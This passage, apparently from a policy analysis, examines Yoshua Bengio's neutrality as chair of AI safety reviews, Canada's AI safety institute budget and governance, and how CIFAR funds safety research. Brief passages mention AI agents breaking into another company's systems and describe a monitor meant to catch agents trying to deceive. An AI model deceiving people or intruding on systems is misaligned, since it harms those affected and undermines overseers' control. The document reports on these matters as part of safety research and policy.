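It is unclear whether the administration disliked the content or was withdrawing from international work on AI in general. The second explanation has some support, because in the same month the administration insisted on a recorded UN vote on the scientific panel and then voted against the panel. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. She also complained that the UN had not been transparent in choosing the members, and said that Washington would not cede authority over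 AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

Only some of this would apply to the Report, which is not a UN project and has no power to regulate anything. But China nominates a member of the Report's advisory panel too, and an administration suspicious of international bodies might not distinguish the Report from a UN project.

The effect on the text was probably small. A government that nominates nobody loses a chance to comment, but no government has a veto. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the 2026 edition, and the leading American developers still commented on drafts. Similarly, two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the UN panel that their government voted against.

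The loss of authority is more serious. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can do more than any other to change how they behave, and it can easily ignore a review it has declined to support. Bengio said that the more international agreement there is on understanding AI, the better. Relations had not improved by September 2026, when President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes" in the week before Bengio posted his Security Council speech.

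### Whether an advocate can chair a neutral review

Bengio's campaigning gives sceptics a reasonable ground for doubting his neutrality. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), a September opinion article for TIME, Bengio wrote that recent cybersecurity incidents had provided "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". He may be right, but a scientific review would have to treat the claim as an open question. When agents break into another company's systems, the incident could be an early case of lost control or the result of poor security by a developer that gave them too much access. Bengio has already published his answer, and he could now preside over a chapter that is supposed to weigh both explanations.

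Someone who expects catastrophe may find alarming studies more interesting than reassuring ones, and may honestly believe that the space he gives them reflects their quality. As chair, Bengio has the last word on the Report's content, so he has many opportunities to act on such a preference. Even if he never does, a government that dislikes the findings can cite his articles as a reason to disregard them.

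The objection had less force against the Report by the time the TIME article appeared, because Bengio's term as its chair may have ended in March. But he was in the middle of a three-year term on the UN panel. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and will almost certainly have to cover the incidents he wrote about.

Collective authorship is a partial defence. Bengio shared the work on the 2026 edition with dozens of writers and advisers, some of whom disagree with him about the risks. But he chose both groups, so they were a weaker check on him than one might expect from their number. The defence is stronger for the UN panel, whose members do not owe him their places. According to the UN's machine transcript of the July briefing, Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because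 the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, such a panel is more likely to understate the dangers than to exaggerate them, whatever its co-chairs believe.

At the same briefing, reporters asked Bengio several times what governments should do, and he declined to make recommendations on the panel's behalf. One reporter said the IPCC had spent years describing climate science without getting governments to act, and suggested that a panel that could not make recommendations would fail in the same way. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. He added that he, Ressa and many of their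 colleagues also take part in policy debates outside the panel, comparing them to climate scientists who felt they had to get involved.

The climate precedent supports only part of Bengio's case. It is a good argument for keeping negotiators away from a scientific text, but it does not settle whether the person in charge of that text should also campaign. The UN made one body, the panel, responsible for evidence and another, the Global Dialogue, responsible for policy, while Bengio does both jobs. In July he told reporters at the UN that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Less than three months later he asked the Security Council for licences and compulsory insurance.

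Requiring the chair to keep quiet would also have drawbacks. Anyone who knows enough about advanced AI to chair such a review is likely to have opinions about it. Because Bengio states his publicly, readers at least know what they are, while a rule against voicing them would only hide them.

Disclosure is a more practical safeguard, but the UN's rules on it are incomplete. Members must declare financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and keep the declarations up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them. Bengio has an interest to declare because Germany, one of the panel's donors, joined Canada in September 2026 in committing up to C$300 million to LawZero, the laboratory he co-leads. Nothing suggests that the money has affected the panel's findings, but readers should be able to look up the connection without piecing it together from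 two separate announcements.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the British delegate urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. It was good advice, and Britain could apply it to the Report as well. If the Report's secretariat published the reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, readers could check whether the chair's opinions had affected the text.

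## How Canada divides the money and authority of its safety institute

As co-directors of the CIFAR program, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot help decide how to spend C$27 million of federal research money, whereas Bengio has no say over a research budget as chair of the Report. The co-directors do not run the Canadian institute and cannot speak for the government. The federal government kept the institute, including its dealings with other countries, inside one of its departments.

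### Where the C$50 million goes

Canada's April 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for the safety institute, which ministers launched in Montréal on 12 November. Khan (2024), in *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, called this an initial budget and part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. The institute therefore received about 2% of the package, while C$2 billion went to computing power. The government set aside another C$50 million to support workers whose jobs AI affects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister.

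A little over half of the institute's money, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR for investigator-led research. The government keeps the other C$23 million for projects at the National Research Council and an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). It does not appear to have published how it divides that money between the two.

Besides grants to professors, CIFAR's C$27 million share subsidises the three national AI institutes (Mila, Vector and Amii) so that they can hire staff scientists to work on safety, according to The Logic. A staff scientist is usually a full-time researcher without teaching duties, so this money builds up the institutes more than it supports any one academic.

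The government pays for the two kinds of research under different agreements. CIFAR has a contribution agreement, under which Ottawa gives an outside organisation money for a stated purpose and the recipient has to account for it. The National Research Council has a memorandum of understanding with ISED, an arrangement between two parts of the same government. If a minister wanted different projects from the National Research Council, officials could probably revise the list among themselves. To redirect the CIFAR program, they would have to renegotiate with an independent charity, and the professors involved would probably notice and object. That protection ends with the agreement, after which CIFAR has no claim on federal money.

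### Who is in charge

ISED leads the institute. Among the department's ministers, Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, is responsible for AI. Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, has supported Solomon directly since July 2025 on the prime minister's instructions, according to *Federal Executive Briefing on Canada's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an event notice from the technology industry association TECHNATION. The office that runs the institute presumably reports to Solomon through Schaan.

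Who runs the institute from day to day is harder to establish, because ISED's page about it lists an email address but no director. Outsiders therefore probably associate the institute most with Régis and Papernot, although they lead only the CIFAR program. Officials whom the public cannot easily identify decide which models the institute tests and what it publishes.

The office inside ISED coordinates policy and handles relations with other countries. It and Australia co-lead the international network's research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and audio). The office has also contributed to joint tests of how models behave in different languages, covering Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The institute published its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share about their tests, in July 2026, twenty months after the launch.

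Ministers wanted the National Research Council to work on priorities such as cybersecurity and national security, and on joint projects with safety institutes abroad. By December 2025 the institute had started 13 projects through the council, according to ISED's briefing. These included detecting deepfakes, making robots safer, understanding the risks of autonomous AI agents and designing tests for AI models. The government chooses the questions for this research, though several of the subjects would suit a university laboratory equally well.

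The National Research Council is also represented on the academic side, on the eleven-member council that guides the CIFAR program. Research Money reported that the members are Régis, Papernot and nine others from the National Research Council, the three national AI institutes, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR. The government can therefore give its views when the council sets the program's priorities, but it cannot outvote the other members.

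Bengio advises the institute from outside this structure. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists him as chair of a group that the government set up in February 2025 to advise ministers and the institute on AI risks and to help set the institute's research priorities. CIFAR had already chosen his review as the first guide to its own program. His opinions therefore inform Canadian safety research through both the group and the review, but neither gives him control of any money.

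This arrangement allows conflicts of interest. Bengio was still Mila's scientific director when the group began, and Mila's researchers can benefit if the institute prioritizes the subjects they study. But Canada has few senior experts on AI safety, and a rule against advisers with such connections would exclude most of them. Publishing the group's advice would be more practical, because other researchers could compare it with the projects later funded.

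The institute's position inside ISED raises a different question about its independence. ISED is responsible for helping Canadian technology companies grow, and one of the most important is Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments. In August 2025, the government signed an agreement with Cohere to explore using its products in public services. The institute also has an agreement to work with Cohere on safety research and testing. If those tests found a serious flaw, officials would have to report it while working for a department that wants Cohere to succeed.

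Nothing suggests that ISED has softened or withheld a result. But Britain's institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which at least separates testing from promoting a particular industry. Canada's main safeguard is the CIFAR program, where professors can publish awkward findings without asking a minister. The program's co-directors said in 2025 that its research would generally be public and open source.

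### What Mila does

CIFAR signed the agreement with the government, receives the money and runs the Canadian institute's research program. People sometimes mistakenly, but understandably, assume that Mila runs the institute or its research. Ministers announced the institute in Montréal, Bengio and Mila's chief executive both welcomed it in official statements, and Régis holds her AI chair at Mila.

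Mila has the same formal role as Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. It collaborates on the research, is represented on the council that guides the program, and can receive a subsidy for safety scientists. Each national institute also has a team that works with industry, which helps the program keep in touch with companies. At the launch, Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, said Mila was pleased to "contribute to the Institute's efforts".

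Mila has a more direct responsibility for the Report because it supplies the writers under contract. The Canadian government put CIFAR between itself and the three national institutes. This spares ministers from choosing between Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton, but it brings in few new people because CIFAR has distributed federal AI money to the same three institutes since 2017.

### The older money behind the same professors

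That earlier money came through the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the government describes as the world's first funded national AI strategy. It began with C$125 million in the 2017 budget, and the 2021 budget added more than C$443 million. In 2024 The Logic put the total at C$568.8 million and reported that most of it helped universities recruit and keep leading professors. Further money in late 2024 raised the total to about C$742 million.

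The larger figure overstates how much academics received because it includes C$275 million for the Global Innovation Clusters, groups that encourage businesses to adopt Canadian technology. Even if all of the first C$125 million counts as support for research and talent, such support makes up only about 45% of the C$742 million.

For professors, the most important part is the C$208 million over ten years that the government gave CIFAR in the strategy's second phase. CIFAR uses it to attract and keep researchers, maintain research centres at Mila, Vector and Amii, and train students. The three institutes also share C$60 million over five years and a further C$24 million over two years from 2025–26. Ottawa provides these two sums to help businesses adopt and sell AI, so the institutes cannot freely spend them on safety.

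The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are the part of this system that supports individual academics most directly. CIFAR normally appoints a chair for five years and can renew the appointment. The money pays for the professor's research and student training, and BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* describes it as long-term and dedicated. Because the funding doesn't end with a single project, a professor can keep a research group together and change direction as the field changes.

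There seems to be no standard published value for a chair, but if CIFAR spent the entire C$208 million on 130 chairs over the decade, each would receive an average of C$160,000 a year. The true federal average is probably lower, since the same money also pays for research centres and training. C$160,000 a year could pay for a few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, but not for training a large AI model.

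Chairholders do not have to work on safety, although the government calls the chairs part of its support for safe AI. Parvin Mousavi, at Vector, applies machine learning to ultrasound and robotic data to detect cancer and stroke earlier. Reihaneh Rabbany, at Mila, helped build a fact-checking assistant for journalists, which only some people would count as safety research. Régis's and Papernot's chairs supported their research before the CIFAR program existed and do not depend on it continuing.

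Professors also need computing power, and the institute's C$50 million was never enough to provide it. The second phase of the older strategy included C$40 million over five years for computing at the three institutes. In 2022 researchers asked the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the public provider, for almost five times as much time on its AI chips as it could offer. Papernot told a CIFAR webinar in February 2025 that even the C$2 billion in the 2024 budget was "really just keeping us afloat". He had an interest in asking for more, but he was hardly exaggerating, since companies were then spending billions of dollars on their own models.

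### What the June 2026 strategy adds

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The full text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, includes C$50 million to expand the Canadian institute. The institute is to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models.

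This appears to be new money rather than the 2024 commitment announced again, although the amount is the same. CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap'* (2026), a Canadian Press report, calls it an additional C$50 million, and BetaKit lists it among increases to existing programs. The two commitments total C$100 million.

The strategy sets no period for spending the second C$50 million. Five years is most likely, since the Prime Minister's announcement describes the strategy as a five-year plan and officials expected most of its results by 2031. The strategy also doesn't specify how the institute will divide the money. Tracking risks and testing models are mainly the government's work, so ISED and the National Research Council may receive more than they did the first time, but CIFAR could still receive a large share for technical research.

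The total may also change again. In November, NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) reported that the new federal budget included money for digital regulation and AI governance, as well as support for 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

The strategy offers academics more outside the safety institute than inside it. The government plans to add about 70 AI chairs, raising the number from 130 to nearly 200, according to McLauchlan's (2026) *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. If University Affairs' count of 143 chairs in the same month is right, the increase will be closer to 57. Another C$130 million will help the three national institutes commercialise research, partly by supporting "founders-in-residence" who build companies on scientific discoveries. University of Georgia's *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious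 and the hard part starts now*, a reposted news article, puts the total for expanding the three institutes at nearly C$350 million, which presumably includes the commercialisation money and may include the new chairs.

A government spokesperson valued the strategy's new and expanded funding at C$2.3 billion. The safety institute's share is about 2%, as it was in the 2024 package, so ministers increased its budget roughly in line with other new federal spending on AI. In those two years, AI systems became much more capable and the government's language about their risks became more urgent. The percentage is a crude measure, since laws and inspections can protect people cheaply while data centres are expensive.

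### Safety as a route to adoption

The strategy argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It aims for 60% of businesses to adopt AI by 2034, up from 12%, but sets no comparable target for safety. Critics of the plan focused on this imbalance.

On the day the AI strategy was launched, Ha (2026) wrote in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the strategy lacked details on how the government would protect Canadians from possible harm. Melissa Lantsman, the deputy Conservative leader, said the promised privacy and safety measures were "nowhere to be found in the document". Don Davies of the left-wing New Democratic Party called the strategy reckless and predicted that mass adoption would cost jobs.

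Lantsman was exaggerating, since protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars and covers privacy, online safety, elections and the institute's new money. The more convincing criticism is that most of these protections depended on laws the government had yet to present. Taylor Owen, a member of the task force that advised on the strategy, made this point, arguing that including substantive protections in the strategy itself would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were "a core part" of the country's AI ambitions (quoted in Rieger, 2026, *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?*).

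Critics had reason to be impatient. The government introduced its previous attempt at such a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022, but the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Without such a law, the safety institute's findings can protect people only if companies act on them voluntarily or ministers use other powers.

Carney answered that more information would follow within weeks, including legislation on privacy and protecting children. The government replies more broadly in the strategy that trust "is not a brake on innovation" and that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. Louis Tetu, executive chairman of the software company Coveo and another task force member, defended the emphasis on adoption more directly. "The more you use something, the more you can improve it," he said, according to CFA's *Ottawa's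 AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, a reposted news report.

Régis and Papernot had made the same argument for their program in early 2025. The argument is a sensible way to defend a research budget to a government that wants economic growth. It also fits many other cases, such as a hospital that will not buy a diagnostic tool until someone has shown that it protects patients' data.

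People can come to think AI is safe without its becoming any safer. The strategy notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. A government that mainly wants adoption will be inclined to treat that fear as an obstacle and answer it with training and certification labels, whereas one that mainly wants safety would first ask whether the fear is justified. The two aims conflict when an evaluation finds that a popular system is dangerous, because publishing the result would reduce trust and adoption. The strategy rightly promises transparent evaluations, but it does not explain who could make ISED publish a result that its minister disliked.

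### What Korea and Britain expect

Two agreements in 2026 added to the institute's duties. On 8 July it signed a memorandum of understanding with its Korean counterpart, which ISED's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) presents as a way to advance both AI innovation and safety. Such memorandums usually commit the partners to cooperate without requiring either to spend a set amount.

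The renewed partnership with Britain, announced in London on 13 October, is more demanding. ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) provides for regular exchanges about emerging risks, testing methods and the capabilities of the most advanced models. The two countries will also work on common security standards and share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

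ISED's statement includes no funding for these plans. It describes Canada's contribution as research and Britain's as expertise in testing, which fits how each country has built its institute. But professors with CIFAR grants cannot do most of the work required by the agreement. Sharing sensitive intelligence and negotiating standards are jobs for officials, so the work will fall mainly on the government's side of the Canadian institute.

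Testing also requires access to the models. In June, Rieger reported that the Canadian government had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the wider public. The institute will still need enough specialists and computing power to use such access.

### The yearly figures

The federal commitments cover different periods, so yearly averages make them easier to compare. The figures below come from ISED's briefing, the 2026 strategy and CIFAR's launch announcement. The averages are calculated on the assumption that both parts of the first C$50 million run for the full five years.

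| Federal commitment | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian institute, announced 2024 | C$50 million | 5 years | C$10 million |
| of which the CIFAR program | C$27 million | 5 years | C$5.4 million |
| of which the National Research Council and ISED office | C$23 million | 5 years | C$4.6 million |
| Canadian institute, announced 2026 | C$50 million | Not stated | C$10 million if 5 years |
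| CIFAR's older program for AI talent and research | C$208 million | 10 years | C$20.8 million |
| Mila, Vector and Amii, for work with businesses | C$60 million | 5 years | C$12 million |
| Computing power under the Pan-Canadian strategy | C$40 million | 5 years | C$8 million |

CIFAR thus receives almost four times as much each year for AI talent and research in general as for safety research. The second commitment could raise the institute's budget to about C$20 million a year while the two overlap. But the first commitment should run out around 2029, and unless the government renewed it, the budget would then fall by half.

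In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised funding of £66 million a year (roughly C$120 million), about twelve times the Canadian institute's original yearly budget and about six times its budget with the second commitment included. Per person, Britain spends between three and a half and seven times as much as Canada. The UK institute's budget may have changed since it moved to the Cabinet Office.

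The gap is probably wider in testing, because Britain built its institute around government technical staff, while Canada gave more than half of its first commitment to CIFAR. Canadian officials and the National Research Council share an average of C$4.6 million a year from that commitment, about 4% of the British figure, and they have to carry out most of the partnership with Britain.

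## How CIFAR chooses and funds safety research

Professors compete for part of CIFAR's C$27 million by answering calls for proposals. Between June 2025 and March 2026, CIFAR announced 24 projects in four rounds. Régis and Papernot's main power is choosing the projects, although they share it with a council and work within priorities set partly by the government.

### From call to award

The co-directors chair the eleven-member council, which meets monthly by video. In December 2024 Brooks wrote that the council would "set priorities and make funding decisions", but CIFAR described its job in a recruitment notice as giving advice and guidance. Both can be true if the council picks the projects and CIFAR, which has to account to the federal government for the money, formally approves them. No public document gives the co-directors a veto, so they seem to have less power over grants than Bengio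 has over the text of the Report.

CIFAR filled three of the council's seats through an open competition. Anyone active in Canadian AI, from any discipline, could apply with a CV and a statement of up to 250 words. Members receive a small annual honorarium.

The first call opened on 30 January 2025, the day after Bengio's team published the first full Report. CIFAR planned to fund up to six projects with up to C$100,000 each, and Papernot said the program would try to answer some of the Report's open questions (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). Applicants had four weeks to apply, and CIFAR announced ten winners in June.

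CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) sets out the rules of the second call, which opened that October. One or two professors at Canadian universities could lead a project, and the first had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. Applicants submitted a budget and up to seven pages on their aims and methods. The council and outside experts then scored each proposal, giving 35% of the marks for potential impact on society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% for the applicants' research record, 15% for feasibility and 10% for the mix of disciplines. Because originality counted for more than research record, a little-known researcher could outscore a famous one by proposing a more original idea. Potential impact, which carried the most marks, is the easiest of these criteria to exaggerate, since nobody can check it until years later.

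Winners report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. They also present their findings to the council and at the program's annual meeting.

The research is only partly "investigator-led". Professors propose the questions, but the October call favoured projects in the Canadian institute's priority areas, including synthetic content, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and the governance of risk. Applicants could still propose other topics. One suggested question was how public perceptions of AI safety affect how quickly AI is adopted, which is also the government's main interest in the subject.

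### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, joined the council while the first call was open and won one of its ten grants. There is no evidence that she helped judge her own application, but CIFAR has not said publicly how it kept her out of the decision, and the October call has no rule about conflicts of interest. CIFAR does have a code of conduct for reviewers, which its *Use of Generative AI in the Review of Applications* mentions when forbidding them to paste proposals into online tools.

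Canada's federal granting agencies have more explicit rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest, though these rules do not bind CIFAR. According to a form from CIHR, the health research agency, reviewers may have a conflict if they have applied in the same competition and could influence it, or if they work at an applicant's institution. Under the Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest and Confidentiality* policy, designated agency employees rather than reviewers decide whether a conflict exists and how to manage it.

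All ten winning projects in the first round had an applicant at a university where a council member worked, and six had one at Papernot's or Régis's university. If CIFAR had applied the shared-institution test strictly, at least one council member would have had to step aside for every winning project. This overlap is mostly a result of Canada's size. Members can leave the room when a colleague's proposal comes up, and about half the council could still have voted on even the project with the most connections. CIFAR could reassure outsiders with little effort by publishing who stepped aside from which decision.

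The grants were also concentrated among people CIFAR already funded, which is harder to fix. Each of the first ten projects included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The format may partly explain this, since CIFAR's ordinary AI Catalyst Grants support collaborations between chairholders and other researchers (Brooks and Sposini, 2025, *CIFAR funds seven high-risk, high-reward AI projects*). In the second round, only two of the eight projects included a chairholder. Some researchers still appear more than once. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto shares a first-round grant and co-directs one of the larger networks, and his colleague Zhijing Jin has funding from both 2026 rounds.

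Bengio appears in more roles than anyone else. His review guided the program's first priorities, he chairs the government's advisory group on safe AI, and he won a grant in the first round. Excluding the country's best-known safety researcher from a safety competition would have been odd. But because he both influenced the priorities and received funding, the reviewers need to be visibly independent of him, and CIFAR has published little that would let anyone check whether they are.

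### Small grants and larger networks

The first ten AI safety Catalyst Grants paid C$100,000 each for one year, and each was meant to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR's ordinary AI Catalyst Grants pay at most C$50,000 a year for two years, so each of the first safety grants matched the largest ordinary grant in total but had to be spent in one year. In the second round of safety grants, CIFAR offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years.

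A C$100,000 grant would pay for few researchers. The 2024 federal budget set the government's main research awards at C$40,000 a year for a doctoral student and C$70,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. At those rates, the grant could pay two doctoral students for a year with C$20,000 left over, but a doctorate takes four years or more, so the professor would need other money to keep them. Two postdocs would cost C$140,000 a year, so unless CIFAR pays some of their salaries separately, a professor could hire one full-time and perhaps share the cost of another.

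After paying one postdoc's salary, plus 15% for benefits, a project has about C$20,000 left for everything else. The second call capped computing at 20% of costs, which is also about C$20,000 for a project of this size. If a high-end AI chip rents for C$4 an hour, that buys 5,000 hours, or eight chips running for just under four weeks. A team could use them to test existing models or adjust a small one, but not to train anything close to the leading systems.

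In February 2025 Amazon expected to invest about US$25 billion a quarter, mostly in AI, Research Money reported. At that rate, its spending would match the CIFAR program's five-year budget in under two hours. Régis called the gap between private spending and public safety research a challenge without easy solutions. Papernot suggested that the program could fund ways to make outside scrutiny cheaper, such as cryptographic methods that would put the cost of testing a system for a particular property on the developer rather than the regulator or the public.

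The program's larger awards are Solution Networks, teams of up to six people who build a tool or practice for a specific problem. In November 2025, CIFAR chose two and gave each C$700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Under the standard terms on CIFAR's Solution Networks page, two co-directors each receive C$60,000 a year, four other members each receive C$25,000, and the project receives up to C$60,000 for direct costs, for a maximum of C$280,000 a year. If the safety networks follow the same terms, each has another C$70,000 a year for meetings and extra work.

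One network is building a free, open-source tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence and documents with invented content. Its co-director Maura Grossman, a law and computing scholar, said the tool must be able to detect when its results are uncertain, and that it would be a big help even if it got only "50, 60 or 70 percent of the way". As she points out, many litigants cannot afford an expert witness. But a false alarm could discredit a genuine video, so a tool that accurate would be safe only for deciding what to examine more closely.

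The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often wrongly flag it as toxic or offensive, which can lead platforms to censor its speakers. The team plans to create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, with people in Nigeria helping evaluate the data and models. The International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in poorer countries, is paying part of the cost.

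CIFAR invited proposals for up to three more networks, on synthetic content and on AI safety in the Global South. Proposals were due by 21 April 2026. CIFAR excluded projects that were purely technical or aimed mainly to advance a field of study, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*. CIFAR does not appear to have announced the winners.

### Three projects from the first round

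Bengio's project examines the hidden reasons behind what language models say. A model learns mainly by predicting text that people have written, and people write things for many reasons. Suppose someone posts that a herbal pill cured their cold. The pill may have worked, the cold may have been ending anyway, or the manufacturer may have paid for the post. A model that only imitates the sentence can do so without distinguishing between these explanations. Bengio wants to train AI to propose such explanations and evaluate their accuracy.

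In principle, probability theory already says how to do this. If x is the context, y the statement and z a possible explanation, then

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

An explanation is credible if it was likely to begin with and if it makes the statement likely. Bayes' rule multiplies these two probabilities, then divides by the sum of the same product for every possible explanation. There are far too many explanations to calculate that sum. Bengio's solution is a generative flow network, a model that builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score. The score is usually the product of the two probabilities, so the network can be trained without calculating the sum. If there are three explanations with scores in the ratio 6:3:1, a well-trained network produces them about 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Ordinary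 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the highest score, would tend to produce only the first.

Keeping the less likely explanations matters because Bengio wants to turn the method into a guardrail that monitors AI agents. A monitor could block an action because there was a 10% chance that the agent was trying to deceive someone, even if an innocent explanation was more likely. The main weakness is that an explanation can fit an answer perfectly without being the reason the model gave it. The work is close to the agenda of LawZero, which Bengio launched in the same month as the grant. LawZero plans to build systems that restrain AI agents. C$100,000 is very small compared with what LawZero has since raised, so the grant probably did more to connect students and postdocs with the program than to advance Bengio's plans.

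CIPHER, the second project, is a tool for detecting foreign interference in domestic politics. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI that handles several kinds of media with human expert judgement. After training the model, they intend to deploy it through a global network of civil society organisations.

The human experts are essential because coordinated campaigns are rare among ordinary posts. If one post in 1,000 belonged to a campaign and a detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 out of 100,000 posts and wrongly flag almost 5,000. About 98% of its alarms would be false. Without human review, most of the people flagged as working for a foreign government would be ordinary people. If analysts check the alarms and feed their corrections back into training,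 the model can improve and adapt as the campaigns change tactics. But this takes analysts' time, which small civil society groups may not have. In January 2026 Davidson described the system as still in development.

Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia leads the third project, on diffusion models, which generate most AI images. During training, a developer mixes random noise into a picture, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that it can remove it. In simplified form the noisy picture is

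x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε,

where x_0 is the original, ε is the noise, and b_t grows with each step until almost nothing of the original remains. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Usually it combines patterns from many pictures. But if one picture appears many times in the training data, or is very unusual, the model can reduce its errors by learning that picture almost exactly. Someone may later be able to make it reproduce a private photograph or a scanned document.

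The surest remedy is to delete the picture and retrain the model from scratch, but that is too expensive to do for every complaint. Park is working on cheaper ways to remove the influence of problematic data while keeping the model useful, and on reducing its ability to generate explicit images. Too strong a correction can damage the model's handling of harmless pictures, while a weak one may only make the private image harder to retrieve. Papernot's group has studied the same problem, known as machine unlearning. In a field this small, a co-director will often be among the people best qualified to assess a proposal and also have a professional interest in its subject.

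According to Davidson's summary, CIFAR's review of 2025 also included work from the national institutes. Vector assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, and Mila set up an AI Safety Studio to study companion chatbots and develop safeguards for vulnerable users. Neither project was among the ten Catalyst Grants or the two networks. Both probably used the program's funding for institute staff, who can produce results faster than a professor who first has to hire a postdoc.

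### Known risks before existential risk

In a February 2025 webinar, the co-directors said the program would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and discrimination. It would consider later whether AI much more intelligent than people might threaten humanity's survival. They said it would not fund research on AI's environmental effects, because they wanted to focus its limited money on safety.

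This was narrower than the program's stated remit. CIFAR promises on its program page to address "both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI systems", and Davidson's summary of the first year lists the loss of human control among its concerns. The two positions are consistent, since the co-directors had said only that they would start with nearer risks, but the order matters because the money is due to run out after five years.

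The program soon turned to longer-term problems. Three of its first ten grants were for work directly on aligning or controlling AI systems. One was Bengio's, and another went to McIlraith for extracting formal rules for AI agents from documents such as training manuals. The third went to Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics and is using debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms. Together with four alignment projects that CIFAR added in February 2026, these grants total C$960,000, a little under a quarter of the announced award money. None of the 24 project descriptions mentions human extinction, but methods for controlling agents can be useful whether or not one expects a catastrophe.

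The remaining money has gone mainly to harms that people can already observe. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes one example, the second Catalyst round, which funded eight teams. One will test whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' attitudes more than a single conversation does. Another will study when artificial empathy leads people to trust medical advice too much. A third is working with Indigenous communities on a model for governing AI and data, and economists at the University of British Columbia are helping to design a way to certify AI for particular professional roles.

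There is a good case for starting with existing harms, because researchers can measure them and find out within a year or two whether a remedy works, while theories about systems that do not yet exist are difficult to test. The program was also meant to build a community, and Canada had few specialists in existential risk but many in privacy, security and law. A new program with a small budget needed early results that a minister could defend. Political support was already weakening. By June 2025 governments were putting more emphasis on AI adoption, which worried Régis, CKOM reported.

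The case against starting with familiar problems depends largely on timing. Bengio's 2023 estimate for the arrival of human-level AI is a range that begins in 2028, before the program's initial funding runs out. If he is right, the program may reach the most serious problems too late. Existing harms also have more potential funders. Banks have reasons to pay for fraud detection, and the National Research Council already uses other money from the Canadian institute to work on deepfakes, but few businesses lose sales today for lack of a way to control future systems.

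On balance, the choice was reasonable in early 2025, when the program had no researchers and the co-directors described it as a starting point. It would be harder to defend as a permanent policy. AI agents have since broken into another company's systems, so researchers can now study loss of control from real incidents. If CIFAR receives a large enough share of the C$50 million that Ottawa added to the institute's budget in June 2026, it could expand this work without abandoning the rest.

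CIFAR compromised less on environmental effects, since none of the 24 projects is about them. This also departed from CIFAR's own roadmap, because the 2025 edition of the Report covered the environment. A year later, Bengio's team dropped the subject too. Measuring the energy and water use of data centres takes different expertise, and other funders can pay for it. Still, the same government is paying for new data centres and has an interest in not looking too closely at their environmental effects, which independent academics would have been well placed to study.

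### The Alignment Project

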